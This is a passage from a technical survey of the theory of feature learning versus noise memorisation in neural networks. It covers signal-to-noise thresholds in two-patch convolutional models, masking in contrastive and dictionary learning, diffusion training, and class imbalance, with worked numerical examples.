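$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma_p\sqrt d}.$$

The network applies the same hidden weight vectors, or filters, to both patches and adds up the results. Its activation is $\max(z,0)^q$ with $q>2$, and its output weights are fixed. Half of the filters count towards label $+1$ and half towards $-1$. Every gradient step moves a filter by a combination of $\mu$ and the $n$ noise vectors in the training set, so at any time

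$$w=w^{(0)}\pm\gamma\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2}+\sum_{i=1}^n\rho_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2},$$

with the sign set by the label that the filter supports. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and $\rho_i$ how far it has memorised the noise of example $i$.

The two compete. Early in training, the filter's response to the signal, $a=w\cdot\mu$, grows at a rate proportional to $\|\mu\|^2a^{q-1}$, because all the examples share the signal and push in the same direction. Its response to one example's noise, $b=w\cdot\xi_i$, grows at a rate proportional to $\|\xi_i\|^2b^{q-1}/n$, because only that example pushes it. If the starting weights have size $\sigma_0$, then $a$ starts at about $\sigma_0\|\mu\|$ and $b$ at about $\sigma_0\|\xi_i\|$. The times they take to reach a substantial size are therefore proportional to

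$$\frac{1}{\sigma_0^{q-2}\,\|\mu\|^q}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n}{\sigma_0^{q-2}\,\|\xi_i\|^q}.$$

The second time divided by the first is $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$. Whichever response grows first fits the training labels, which shrinks the gradients and leaves the other response near its starting value.

Cao and colleagues prove that if this ratio, $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$, is above 1 by a logarithmic factor, the network learns the signal and its test loss becomes small. If it is below 1 by a similar factor, the network memorises noise and its test loss stays above a constant. For $n=1000$ and $q=3$, an SNR of 0.2 gives $1000\times0.008=8$, so the network learns the signal eight times faster than it memorises the noise. An SNR of 0.05 gives 0.125, so it memorises the noise eight times faster. Since the SNR is below 1 in both cases, a higher power $q$ favours the noise. At an SNR of 0.1, reaching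 the threshold takes about 1,000 examples for $q=3$ and 10,000 for $q=4$.

These figures illustrate the formula, but the theorem does not cover them. For $q=3$, it requires $d$ to be at least of order $m^4n^4$, where $m$ is the number of filters per label. With 1,000 examples and only ten filters per label, that is $10^{16}$ pixels.

### Why perfect training accuracy does not separate the two outcomes

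In both cases, the training loss falls below any chosen level. A simple linear filter shows how noise alone can achieve this. Take $n=1000$ examples with $d=10^6$ and set

$$w=\sum_i y_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}.$$

The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the filter's response to the noise patch of training example $j$ is $y_j$ plus an error of about $\sqrt{n/d}\approx0.03$. The filter classifies all 1,000 training examples correctly without responding to the signal. On a new example, its output is a random number of size about 0.03, unrelated to the label, so it is right half the time.

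A low training loss therefore shows only that the network has found some way to tell the training examples apart. Testing the network on new examples distinguishes the two outcomes, because these examples contain the same signal but different noise. In a simulation, where $\mu$ and the $\xi_i$ are known, one can also measure $\gamma$ and $\rho_i$ directly.

Memorisation is not always harmful. A network can fit wrong training labels only by memorising something about the mislabelled examples. If it still predicts well on new data, researchers call the overfitting benign.

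### Plain ReLU changes the threshold

The activation affects whether a filter learns the signal, the noise, or both. With ReLU raised to a power above 2, larger responses grow disproportionately fast, so whichever of the two starts with a slightly larger response comes to dominate. With plain ReLU, the gradient does not depend on the size of the response, so an active filter learns the signal and the noise at the same time.

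*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyses this case, but also lets the noise have a component along $\mu$ and reverses each training label with a small probability $p$. The reversed labels push the filters towards $-\mu$, but the proof shows that the loss gradients of any two examples stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training. The correctly labelled majority therefore outweighs the mislabelled examples, and $\gamma$ keeps growing.

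Kou and colleagues prove that $\gamma$ remains in a fixed proportion, of order $\mathrm{SNR}^2$, to the sum of the positive noise coefficients. The outcome on new data then depends on which response is larger. When the network has fitted the training set, each of those coefficients is of order 1, ignoring logarithms, so the response to the signal is about $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. The memorised vectors give the filter a length of about $\sqrt n/(\sigma_p\sqrt d)$, so its response to fresh noise is about $\sqrt{n/d}$. The square of the ratio between the two is

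$$n\,d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4=\frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{\sigma_p^4\,d}.$$

The theorem's error bounds depend on this ratio. When the ratio is above one constant, the test error exceeds $p$, the lowest possible error, by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the ratio grows. When it is below another constant, the test error is at least $p+0.1$. If we ignore the constants, the threshold for $n=1000$ and $d=10^6$ is an SNR of about 0.0056, at which the noise patch is nearly 180 times as long as the signal.

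In simulations, Kou and colleagues trained networks with ten filters per label on 20 examples, 10% of them mislabelled on average. They varied $d$ from 100 to 1,100 and $\|\mu\|$ from 1 to 11, with $\sigma_p=1$. The training loss fell below 0.01 in every case, but the test error ranged from low to high. The test error reached the optimal 10% with $\|\mu\|=5$ and $d=100$, for which the ratio is 125.

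The two theorems cover different ranges of SNR. Kou and colleagues' theorem assumes that $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is small, but this quantity is 40 and 2.5 in the two worked examples for the cubed activation. Where both theorems apply, the two networks can have opposite outcomes at the same SNR, so the SNR alone does not determine whether a network learns useful features. With $n=1000$ and an SNR of 0.01, $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3$ is 0.001, so the network with the cubed activation memorises noise. The ratio for plain ReLU is 10 at $d=10^6$ and grows with $d$, so that network learns the signal from the same distribution.

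The two theorems use different activations, and Kou and colleagues also assume smaller starting weights. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) studies a privacy-preserving variant of gradient descent on signal-and-noise data. It likewise gives conditions under which ordinary gradient descent mainly memorises noise, including a minimum size for the starting weights and a condition on the SNR.

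### Labels that no linear classifier can predict

In these models, a linear classifier built from $\mu$ makes almost no errors apart from the reversed labels. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) replaced the single signal with four. The signal patch contains $a+b$ or $-a-b$ when the label is $+1$, and $a-b$ or $-a+b$ when it is $-1$, with $a$ and $b$ perpendicular. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, a parity of two bits. For a given label, every input is as likely as its negative, so any linear classifier is right exactly half the time.

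The threshold for a ReLU network is still the same as before, up to constants, if the angle $\theta$ between the signals $a+b$ and $a-b$ is more than 60 degrees. At smaller angles, the proof leaves a gap, because the condition for success exceeds the condition for failure by a factor of order $m/(1-\cos\theta)^2$, where $m$ is the number of filters per label. The condition for success also assumes a different size for the starting weights.

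Simulations suggest that the simple threshold holds more widely. Meng and colleagues used 40 filters per label and $\cos\theta=0.8$, which makes the factor about 1,000. They varied the number of examples $n$ from 4 to 598 at $d=200$, and plotted accuracy against $n$ and $\sigma_p^4d/\|\mu\|^4$. The contours of equal accuracy were straight lines, as expected if accuracy depends on the ratio of the two.

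### Random label flips during training

Changing the optimiser can make a network generalise where it otherwise would not, even on the same data distribution. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) analysed the two-patch model with the squared ReLU, $q=2$, when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is small. Ordinary gradient descent fits the training set, but its test error is at least 24%. Label noise gradient descent flips each training label with a small probability, redrawing the flips at every step. Its training loss never becomes small, but its test error is at most $2\exp(-Cd/n^2)$ for some constant $C$, which approaches zero when $d$ is much larger than $n^2$.

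Flipping an example reverses the direction of the update to that example's noise coefficient alone. The proof shows that repeated flips keep the memorised noise from growing beyond a constant level. The signal continues to grow because its update combines all the examples, and only a small share of them are flipped at any step. In this setting, the network with the low training loss fails to learn the useful feature.

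The theorem's conditions on the starting weights can all hold only if $d$ is at least of order $n^4$, which is $10^{12}$ for 1,000 examples. Huang and colleagues also tested the method on real images, training a VGG-16 network on part of CIFAR-10 with noise added to the high-frequency components. Random flips gave higher test accuracy than standard training, and the advantage grew with the amount of noise.

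### Clusters with noise in every coordinate

*Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues, 2021) studies the XOR rule without separate patches. The inputs come from four Gaussian clusters in $D$ dimensions. The cluster centres lie in a plane, each at distance $r$ from the origin, and opposite centres have the same label. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ affects every coordinate, including the two that carry the signal. The paper defines the SNR as $r/\sigma$, which compares the signal with the noise in a single direction. An SNR of 2 in 1,000 dimensions would be about 0.06 by Cao and colleagues' definition.

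Even a classifier that knows the centres makes errors when the clusters overlap. Its error is

$$\frac12\left[1-\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{2}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Refinetti and colleagues derived equations for the overlaps between the neurons and the cluster centres during online SGD. According to these equations, a network with only four ReLU neurons comes close to this error at every SNR they examined, after training on a number of examples proportional to $D$.

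Random features do much worse. With $P$ features and $N$ examples, they beat chance only when the SNR is well above $\sqrt D/\min(P,N)^{1/4}$, which requires both $P$ and $N$ to be well above $D^2/\mathrm{SNR}^4$. The table gives this quantity for $D=10{,}000$.

| SNR | Error of a classifier that knows the centres | $D^2/\mathrm{SNR}^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 6,250,000 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 1,230,000 |
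| 4 | 0.5% | 390,000 |

The label depends on the product of the input's components along two particular directions. A linear readout on fixed features cannot adapt the features to those directions, so in effect it has to estimate weights for all 50 million or so products of two coordinates, whereas the network only needs to find the plane containing the two directions. Kernel methods, including the neural tangent kernel, have the same limit as fixed features. With 20,000 random features, the threshold is an SNR of about 8.4, at which the clusters hardly overlap. Over a wide range of noise levels, therefore, the labels are almost perfectly predictable but fixed features do no better than guessing.

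The analysis is not a full proof, although Refinetti and colleagues say it could be made rigorous. Online SGD never repeats an example, so the network cannot memorise the examples, and the result shows only that it can find the signal under noise.

Meng and colleagues informally suggest a similar advantage in their own model. If the signal's length only equals the size of the noise in one pixel, their threshold requires more than about $d$ examples, compared with more than $d^2$ for kernels on a related parity problem. But their theorem assumes that $d$ is at least of order $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so it does not cover training sets that large.

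### Whether the signal patch is too clean

One objection to the two-patch model is that one patch contains only the clean signal $y\mu$, whereas noise in real images usually affects the object itself. In Cao and colleagues' version, the noise in the other patch is orthogonal to $\mu$, so a filter along $\mu$ gives the right answer however strong that noise is. The architecture also helps because it applies the same filters to each patch separately, so it doesn't need to identify which patch holds the signal.

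A calculation suggests that the difficulty at the ReLU threshold comes almost entirely from memorised noise, and that the clean signal patch matters little. Suppose that the signal patch also contained noise of standard deviation $\sigma_p$ per pixel. The response of a filter along $\mu$ to this patch would then have the wrong sign with probability $\Phi(-\|\mu\|/\sigma_p)$. At the threshold, ignoring constants, $\|\mu\|/\sigma_p=(d/n)^{1/4}$. The theorem requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$, so this ratio is at least $n^{1/4}$, which is 5.6 for 1,000 examples. The extra noise would therefore reverse the sign at most about once in 100 million inputs.

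Earlier theorems are consistent with this. Meng and colleagues report that results for logistic regression on clusters with noise in every coordinate imply the same threshold, and that a 2022 analysis of fully connected networks on such clusters gives a matching upper bound on the error. Neither model has a separate signal patch. The comparison does not extend to the $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ threshold, because its derivation relies on applying the activation to the signal and the noise separately. If both were in the same patch, the activation would act on their sum.

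The objection applies more strongly to another simplification. In the two-patch model, the signal is the same vector in every image, apart from its sign, so all $n$ examples reinforce a single direction. An object that appears in many shapes and positions would divide the examples among many directions. If there were 100 equally common and perpendicular versions of the signal, only about $n/100$ examples would reinforce each one. The worked example with $n=1000$, $q=3$ and an SNR of 0.2 would then have a ratio of 0.08 instead of 8, and the network would learn the noise rather than the signal.

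## Dense noise when training has no labels

In the two-patch model, the labels tie the training objective to the signal. Without them, the objective doesn't mark any part of the input as relevant, so what a network learns depends more on the relative size of signal and noise, and on how each is spread over inputs and pixels.

Contrastive learning is a common way to train on unlabelled images. The network turns an input $x$ into a vector of hidden activations, $f(x)$. Training takes two altered copies of one image, called views, and makes their activations similar while pushing those of different images apart. For views $x'$ and $x''$, the loss is

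$$-\tau\log\frac{e^{f(x')\cdot f(x'')/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{f(x')\cdot f(u)/\tau}},$$

where $u$ runs over $x''$ and a batch of other images, and $\tau$ is a constant. The alterations, such as cropping or changing colours, are called augmentations.

*Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) analyses this method on noisy dictionary inputs $x=M\phi+\zeta$. The $D$ patterns are perpendicular, and each is present with probability of order $\log\log D/D$ and a random sign. The noise has variance of order $\sqrt{\log D}/D$ in each of the $d$ pixels. For 100 patterns and 10,000 pixels, with the hidden constants set to 1, an image contains 1.5 patterns on average, each of length 1, and noise of length 15. The noise along any single pattern is only about 0.15, so a neuron aligned with a pattern could easily detect that pattern.

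If training uses no augmentation, the two views are identical. Wen and Li prove that the network's activations for a whole input then become almost parallel to its activations for the noise alone. The loss is still close to zero, because the noise is different in every image and so identifies each one. A linear classifier on these activations fails. (The stated result is that its accuracy tends to zero, which cannot be literally true for two classes, since reversing every answer would make it nearly perfect. Chance level is presumably what they mean.)

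The augmentation in their positive result is a random mask. It assigns each pixel independently and with equal probability to one of the two views, doubling the pixel's value in that view and setting it to zero in the other. After training, every pattern has some neurons that respond only to it. A linear classifier can then predict the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients almost perfectly from about $D^{1.001}$ labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors.

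### Why the masks remove noise and keep patterns

A short calculation for the start of training explains the difference. Each neuron has a threshold that starts at zero, where its output is simply $w\cdot x$. The other images in the batch contribute almost nothing at first, so a gradient step adds a multiple of the average of $(w\cdot x'')\,x'$ to the weights. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, this average is

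$$\Sigma w\ \text{ without masks},\qquad\big(\Sigma-\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma)\big)\,w\ \text{ with masks}.$$

The diagonal disappears because no pixel is in both views. Noise that is independent across pixels contributes only to the diagonal, so the masks remove its contribution completely. A pattern spread over many pixels contributes mostly off the diagonal, through the correlations between its pixels.

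In the example above, the masked update makes the weights grow at a rate of about 0.015 along each pattern and practically zero in all other directions. Without masks, the rates are 0.037 along each pattern and 0.021 in each of the 9,900 other directions. The pattern part of the weights grows faster even without masks, but it starts with only 1% of their squared length, so it would overtake the noise part only once the noise part had grown about 25-fold. The two rates become equal in the theorem's limit of large $D$, but their ratio is still about 1.7 for a million patterns. At realistic sizes, whether training without masks fails therefore depends on how small the starting weights are and how far pixels outnumber patterns.

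The calculation also shows why the theorem needs each pattern to cover many pixels. A one-pixel pattern would appear in only one view, so the masks would remove it along with the noise. But the masks would not remove irrelevant variation that many pixels share, such as a colour cast. Cropping had a similar problem in Wen and Li's experiments on CIFAR-10, where networks trained with cropping alone kept dense mixtures of colour features. When training also distorted the colours, the neurons fired on fewer images and learned clearer edges and shapes. The evidence consists of pictures of filters, plots of the activations and histograms, which show the kind of change the theory predicts but do not test its rates.

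Baradad and colleagues found in 2021 that contrastive learning on fractal noise, or on images of randomly overlapping shapes, produces useful features for real photographs. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) takes this finding as one of its puzzles. Unlike the noise in the theorem, these images have correlations between pixels.

The masks direct the weights towards the space that the patterns span, but separating the patterns from one another also requires sparse coefficients. As the thresholds rise, each neuron responds mainly to images with the patterns it started closest to and grows towards them, much as in Allen-Zhu and Li's supervised model. If the coefficients were Gaussian with equal variances instead, rotating the patterns among themselves would not change the distribution of the inputs, so no method could identify them without labels. In the proof, the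 thresholds rise on a preset schedule, although Wen and Li report that they also rise without one on synthetic data. The proof also assumes fresh images at every step, so it does not cover memorisation of a fixed training set.

### Masking when the learned dictionary is too large

Masking also helps in dictionary learning, where the standard objective is the squared error of reconstructing each input from at most $k$ learned patterns. The true number of patterns is unknown in practice, so the learned dictionary may be larger than the true one. *Hiding Data Helps* (Chidambaram, Wu et al., 2023) proves that with noisy inputs, a sufficiently oversized dictionary can achieve a lower error than the true one while staying a fixed distance away from it, even with unlimited data and a perfect search for the best $k$ patterns.

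The wrong dictionary has an advantage because it contains a close approximation to every combination of two true patterns, so it can approximate a combination of $2k$ true patterns within the limit of $k$ columns. The input contains at most $k$ patterns, which leaves at least $k$ of the $2k$ to fit noise. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate, this lowers the squared error by an amount of order $k\sigma^2$. The advantage remains when the signal is stronger, though the dictionary may need to be larger. For bounded signals, the proof uses about $D^2d$ columns, ignoring constants, which is 4 million for 200 patterns in 100 dimensions.

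The remedy is to choose the $k$ patterns and their coefficients using some of the coordinates and measure the error on the others. Fitting the noise in the visible coordinates then does not help predict the hidden ones, because the noise is independent between them. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the true dictionary's masked error approaches the minimum as the signal grows, if the visible parts of the patterns have a coherence below about $1/(2k-1)$. This bound is essentially the condition under which a simple threshold detects every pattern correctly. The theorem is about the minimum of the objective and does not show that training finds the true dictionary.

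The experiments used much smaller dictionaries than the proof, with up to 1,000 columns for 200 true patterns in 100 dimensions. The 1,000 training inputs each contained five patterns and noise about as large as the signal. Each step of masked training used 90 coordinates to choose the patterns and the other 10 to measure the error. With every oversized dictionary, standard training ended further from the true patterns than it began. Masked training started from a dictionary built from extra sample inputs and ended closer to the true patterns at every size except 1,000 columns, where the dictionary could store each training input as a column. When the noise standard deviation was a tenth as large, both methods recovered the patterns almost perfectly, so masking helps only when there is substantial noise to fit.

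A related test on sparse autoencoders gave less uniform results. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) compares training with and without masking on five measures at four levels of sparsity. Masking scored better in 14 of the 20 comparisons. At all four levels it reduced absorption, a fault in which the unit for a specific feature activates on some inputs in place of the unit for a more general one. But at the two sparsest levels, autoencoders trained with masking explained slightly less of the variance.

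### Diffusion training and classification on the same data

Ordinary reconstruction has to reproduce noise as well as patterns. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) compares it with joint embedding methods, such as contrastive learning, which match the activations of two views of an input. When irrelevant features are weak, the largest components of the input are the important ones, so reconstruction is preferable if little is known about suitable augmentations. Joint embedding is more robust when irrelevant features are strong.

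Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, also learn without labels. Training adds fresh Gaussian noise to an image each time it is used, and the network learns to predict that noise. Any noise already in the image stays the same, so it is part of the content that the network has to distinguish from the fresh noise.

*On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares diffusion training with classification on two-patch inputs. The data has two perpendicular signal vectors, one per class, and the networks square each neuron's response. In the classifier, the gradient is proportional to the response, so responses grow exponentially at first. Early in diffusion training, they grow by a nearly constant amount at each step.

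Suppose a classifier's responses to signal and noise both start at 0.001, and the signal response has twice the growth rate of the noise response. When the signal response reaches 1, the noise response is only about 0.03. If both responses instead grew by constant increments, with the signal's increments twice as large, the signal response would end up only about twice as large as the noise response.

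Han and colleagues prove that the classifier learns almost only the signal when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is above one constant, and almost only the noise when it is below another. For the diffusion network, they prove that the training path contains a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) at which the network's response to the signal, divided by its response to the noise, is of order $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. In their simulations with 30 examples and 1,000 pixels per patch, noise quickly dominated the classifier when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ was 0.75, and signal quickly dominated when it was 6.75. The diffusion network's ratio stayed at the predicted order in both cases.

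They also placed 100 images of handwritten zeros and ones next to patches of pure noise. When they dimmed the digits to a tenth of their brightness, the classifier responded mainly to the noise patch, while the diffusion network's reconstructions contained both the digit and the noise. At half brightness, the classifier relied mainly on the digits, and the diffusion network still learned both.

Balanced features are not necessarily useful. If $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 0.01, the predicted response to noise is about 100 times the response to the signal. Classification also does not always switch sharply. In the plain ReLU classifier of Kou and colleagues, the response to the signal is also about $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ times the response to memorised noise, so the contrast here depends on the squared activation as well as the training objective. The theorems require $d$ to be at least of order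 $n^7m^5$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. For the simulated values of $n$ and $m$, that is about $7\times10^{16}$, so the simulations are far from meeting the theorems' conditions.

### Rare patterns

Rare classes also cause problems in supervised training, but there we can give their examples more weight. Without labels, we don't know which examples to reweight. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends Wen and Li's model to a one-layer transformer and to patterns with unequal frequencies. Each matching pair consists of two inputs with the same patterns but independent noise, so the analysis does not need masks to separate the noise.

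At first, the weights grow along each pattern at a rate proportional to its frequency. Neurons that started unusually well aligned with one pattern then specialise in it, while others learn mixtures of patterns. In the final network, a neuron has smaller weights along rarer patterns.

The theorem also guarantees that at least about $m\,D^{-1/r^2}$ of the $m$ neurons specialise in each pattern, and that a neuron mixes at most about $D^{1-r^2}$ patterns, where $r$ is the frequency of the rarest pattern divided by that of the most common one. Ignoring constants, if $D=100$ patterns are equally common, at least $m/100$ neurons specialise in each. At $r=1/2$, the guarantee falls to one neuron in 100 million, and a neuron may mix up to 32 patterns. These are worst-case bounds, and the lower bound is the same for common and rare patterns, so it does not show that real networks lose this many specialised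 neurons. In synthetic experiments, however, Liao and colleagues found that fewer neurons aligned with a pattern as it became rarer.

The paper analyses pruning, a remedy other researchers had already tried. At each step, the algorithm temporarily removes the smallest neurons when it computes the loss, but still updates all the weights. Neurons that specialise in rare patterns tend to be small, so removing them raises the loss on images with those patterns and gives those images more influence on the gradient. The theorem shows that, with pruning, the weight along the rarest pattern no longer depends on $r$, and at least about $m/D$ neurons specialise in that pattern. The proof assumes that pruning removes only neurons aligned with this pattern and that all the other patterns have weights of similar size.

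The experiments trained networks on versions of standard image collections with unequal class sizes, then fitted a linear probe. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most common fifth of the classes and the rarest fifth.

| Data | Largest class ÷ smallest | Accuracy without → with pruning | Gap without → with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.9% → 91.5% | 1.5 → 1.3 |
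| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 74.2% → 81.3% | 5.7 → 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 47.1% → 54.9% | 7.1 → 4.4 |
| ImageNet | 256 | 63.2% → 65.1% | 8.5 → 7.2 |

Pruning raised accuracy in every case, and by much more on the unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 than on the balanced one. On the unbalanced version, the most common and rarest classes gained about equally. The theory predicts stronger learning of rare patterns, which does not by itself explain why the common classes improved so much.

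## Unbalanced classes

Whether it helps to give rare classes more weight depends on the kind of imbalance and on what it has damaged.

Label imbalance means some labels are much more common than others. If 100 out of 10,000 brain scans show a tumour, the imbalance is 99:1. Imbalance is heavy-tailed when many rare labels together make up a large share of the data. A wildlife collection might hold 500 photographs of each of ten common species and five of each of 1,000 rare ones. Half of the 10,000 photographs show a rare species, so a network that never predicted a rare species would be wrong half the time. Word frequencies in text are also heavy-tailed.

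Balanced classes can also contain a minority. Suppose a network must distinguish 1,000 photographs of cows from 1,000 of camels, and 950 of the cows stand on grass while 950 of the camels stand on sand. Cows on sand are then rare, even though the classes are the same size. For a neuron that fires on every image, the first gradient step along a "grass" pattern is proportional to $\tfrac12(0.95-0.05)=0.45$. If the cow's shape is visible in 80% of the cow photographs and none of the camel photographs, the step along that pattern is proportional to only $\tfrac12(0.80-0)=0.4$. Class weights cannot correct this, because the two classes already have equal weight. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Sagawa and colleagues in which very large networks got worse on minority groups even though their overall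 performance improved.

### A biased threshold, slow learning and missing features

A network can have poor accuracy on a rare class for several reasons, which need different remedies. It may have good features but a decision threshold that makes it rarely predict the class, which moving the threshold fixes. It may learn the class's features later than the others, which longer training fixes. If it never learns those features, neither moving the threshold nor training longer helps.

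A biased threshold does not require any fault in training. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, analyse two classes whose inputs are Gaussian with the same covariance. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the class means in standard deviations, and $\eta$ the size of the common class divided by that of the rare one. The classifier with the fewest errors shifts its threshold by $\log\eta$ in favour of the common class. If we leave out an adjustment for the size of the training set, the share of rare examples that it misclassifies is

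$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2}+\frac{\log\eta}{\Delta}\right).$$

For $\Delta=2$, the error on the rare class is 54% at 90:10 and 90% at 99:1, compared with 16% on each class when they are balanced. At 99:1, the classifier's overall error is 0.95%, barely below the 1% from always predicting the common class. The classifier uses the same feature in every case, the input's position along one fixed direction. Moving the threshold back to the midpoint would lower the error on the rare class to 16%, but would raise the error on the common class to 16% as well.

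Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué also varied the imbalance of a gene dataset from 1:1 to 1:400. Recall on the rare class (the share of its examples that a classifier gets right) fell sharply for several kinds of classifier, and parametric methods such as logistic regression got worse first. Logistic regression learns no features, so low recall on a rare class is not evidence of poor features.

### The first gradient step with unequal classes

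A short calculation shows what imbalance does to the features at the start of training. Let $p$ be the share of examples with label $+1$, and let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the average coefficients of a relevant pattern $j$ in the two classes. As in the analysis of Shi and colleagues, the inputs are centred, which means that their average has been subtracted. For a neuron that fires on every input, the first update along the pattern is proportional to

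$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,(\phi_j-\mathbb{E}\phi_j)\big]=2p(1-p)\,(m_+-m_-).$$

Weighting each example by 1 divided by twice its class's share makes each class contribute half of the total. The update is then $\tfrac12(m_+-m_-)$ for every $p$. The table gives both values as multiples of the gap $m_+-m_-$.

| Class sizes | Unweighted signal | Weighted signal | Examples needed for an equally accurate direction |
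|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 × |
| 90:10 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 2.8 × |
| 99:1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 25 × |

The last column is $1/(4p(1-p))$. With $n$ training examples, the estimate of $m_+$ uses only $pn$ of them, so the variance of the estimated gap is proportional to $1/(np(1-p))$. Weighting lengthens the update but cannot make its direction more accurate. Centring the inputs on their training average makes the weighted and unweighted updates of this neuron exactly parallel.

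Weighting has a larger effect on background patterns. Take the clustered images of rectangles and lines, and make the label $+1$ rare at 90:10 without changing what the images in each class look like. Each rectangle is present in three quarters of the $+1$ images and one quarter of the others, and each line in half of both. Without centring or weighting, the update is

$$0.1\times0.75-0.9\times0.25=-0.15$$

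along each rectangle and $(0.1-0.9)\times0.5=-0.4$ along each line. The irrelevant lines would get the larger update simply because most labels are $-1$. Centring changes these values to 0.09 and 0. Weighting changes them to 0.25 and 0, the same as with balanced classes, even if the inputs are not centred.

Centring alone is not enough for a neuron that fires on only some images. If we ignore the small influence of the relevant patterns on whether the neuron fires, its update along a background pattern is

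$$\mathbb{E}[y]\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_j,\,\sigma'(w\cdot x+b)\big).$$

The covariance is positive if the random starting weights favour pattern $j$. With 100 patterns that each appear half the time, a typical starting weight makes the neuron fire about 8 percentage points more often when the pattern is present, which gives a covariance of about 0.02. At 90:10, the leftover along a background pattern is therefore about 0.016 in size, compared with 0.045 along a relevant pattern. But with 5 relevant patterns and 95 background ones, the combined leftovers are longer than the useful part of the update. With the class weights, the leftovers vanish because the average of weight times label is zero.

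Shi and colleagues use these weights in their general theorem only for the first two training steps, which form the features, and use the ordinary loss after that. The number of relevant patterns $k$ must grow at least as fast as $\log^2\!\big(Dmd/(\delta\gamma p_{\min})\big)$, where $p_{\min}$ is the share of the rarer class, $m$ is half the number of neurons, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $\gamma$ is half the gap between the class means. For the dimensions of their simulation, with $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.25$, changing the class ratio from 50:50 to 99:1 raises the smallest permitted $k$ by a little over a third.

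Imbalance matters more than this mild dependence on $p_{\min}$ suggests, because the theorem bounds the overall error $\varepsilon$. At 99:1, a network that always predicts the common class has an error of only 1%. Guaranteeing at most 10% error on the rare class requires $\varepsilon=0.001$, compared with $\varepsilon=0.05$ for balanced classes. The width required by the theorem grows as $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$, so this smaller $\varepsilon$ raises it about 350-fold.

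### Why imbalance did little in the simulations

Shi and colleagues repeated their parity simulation with 80% and 90% of the 50,000 examples in one class. At 80:20, the cosine similarity between the sum of the relevant patterns and the closest neuron was 0.950 after one gradient step and 0.999 after two, compared with 0.848 and 0.997 for balanced classes. They report similar results at 90:10, where a classifier on the hidden layer fitted the training data perfectly after two steps. The fixed-feature NTK method became less stable.

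Accuracy after the first step would have been a misleading measure, because always predicting the common class would have scored 80% at a class ratio of 80:20 and 90% at 90:10. A classifier on the hidden layer scored 78.3% and 92.3% on the training data at those ratios, compared with 51.3% for balanced classes.

The calculation above explains part of the result. With an unweighted loss, imbalance shortens the useful part of the update to 64% of its balanced length at 80:20 and 36% at 90:10, but cosine similarity does not depend on length. The leftover part of the update along background patterns comes from the random starting weights, and the second step replaces the weights again. By then, the weights are small, so the noise injected into the neurons affects more strongly whether they fire. The weighted loss is not mentioned in the description of these runs, so they may have succeeded without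 it.

The task was also an easy test of imbalance. The same direction separates both classes, so examples of the common class help the network find it. Even at 90:10 there were 5,000 rare examples, and the first two steps averaged over almost the whole training set. A rare class with its own patterns and only 50 examples would be a harder case. The similarity is also for only the best of 600 neurons, so it doesn't measure how many others were well aligned.

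### The early drop in minority accuracy

Imbalance affects the neurons' biases much more than their features. For a neuron that fires on every input, the first update to its bias is proportional to the average label. In the 90:10 example that average is $-0.8$, about nine times the magnitude of the 0.09 along each rectangle. With balanced or weighted classes it is zero. Neurons that support the common label become more active and the others less active, so the network first learns to predict the common class for every input.

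*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes the same stage using an exact solution for a linear network. Early in training, the network approaches the best output that does not depend on the input. With unbalanced classes, this output favours the majority class.

Francazi and colleagues call the result the minority initial drop. They trained a network on data with a 60:1 imbalance by full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step. Within the first epoch (one pass through the data), recall rose to 100% on the majority class and fell to zero on the minority class.

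They trace the drop to competition between the gradients of the two classes. Let $g_0$ be the majority's contribution to the gradient, $g_1$ the minority's, and $\alpha$ the angle between them. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the minority's loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\|g_1\|^2\,(1+C\cos\alpha),\qquad C=\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_1\|}.$$

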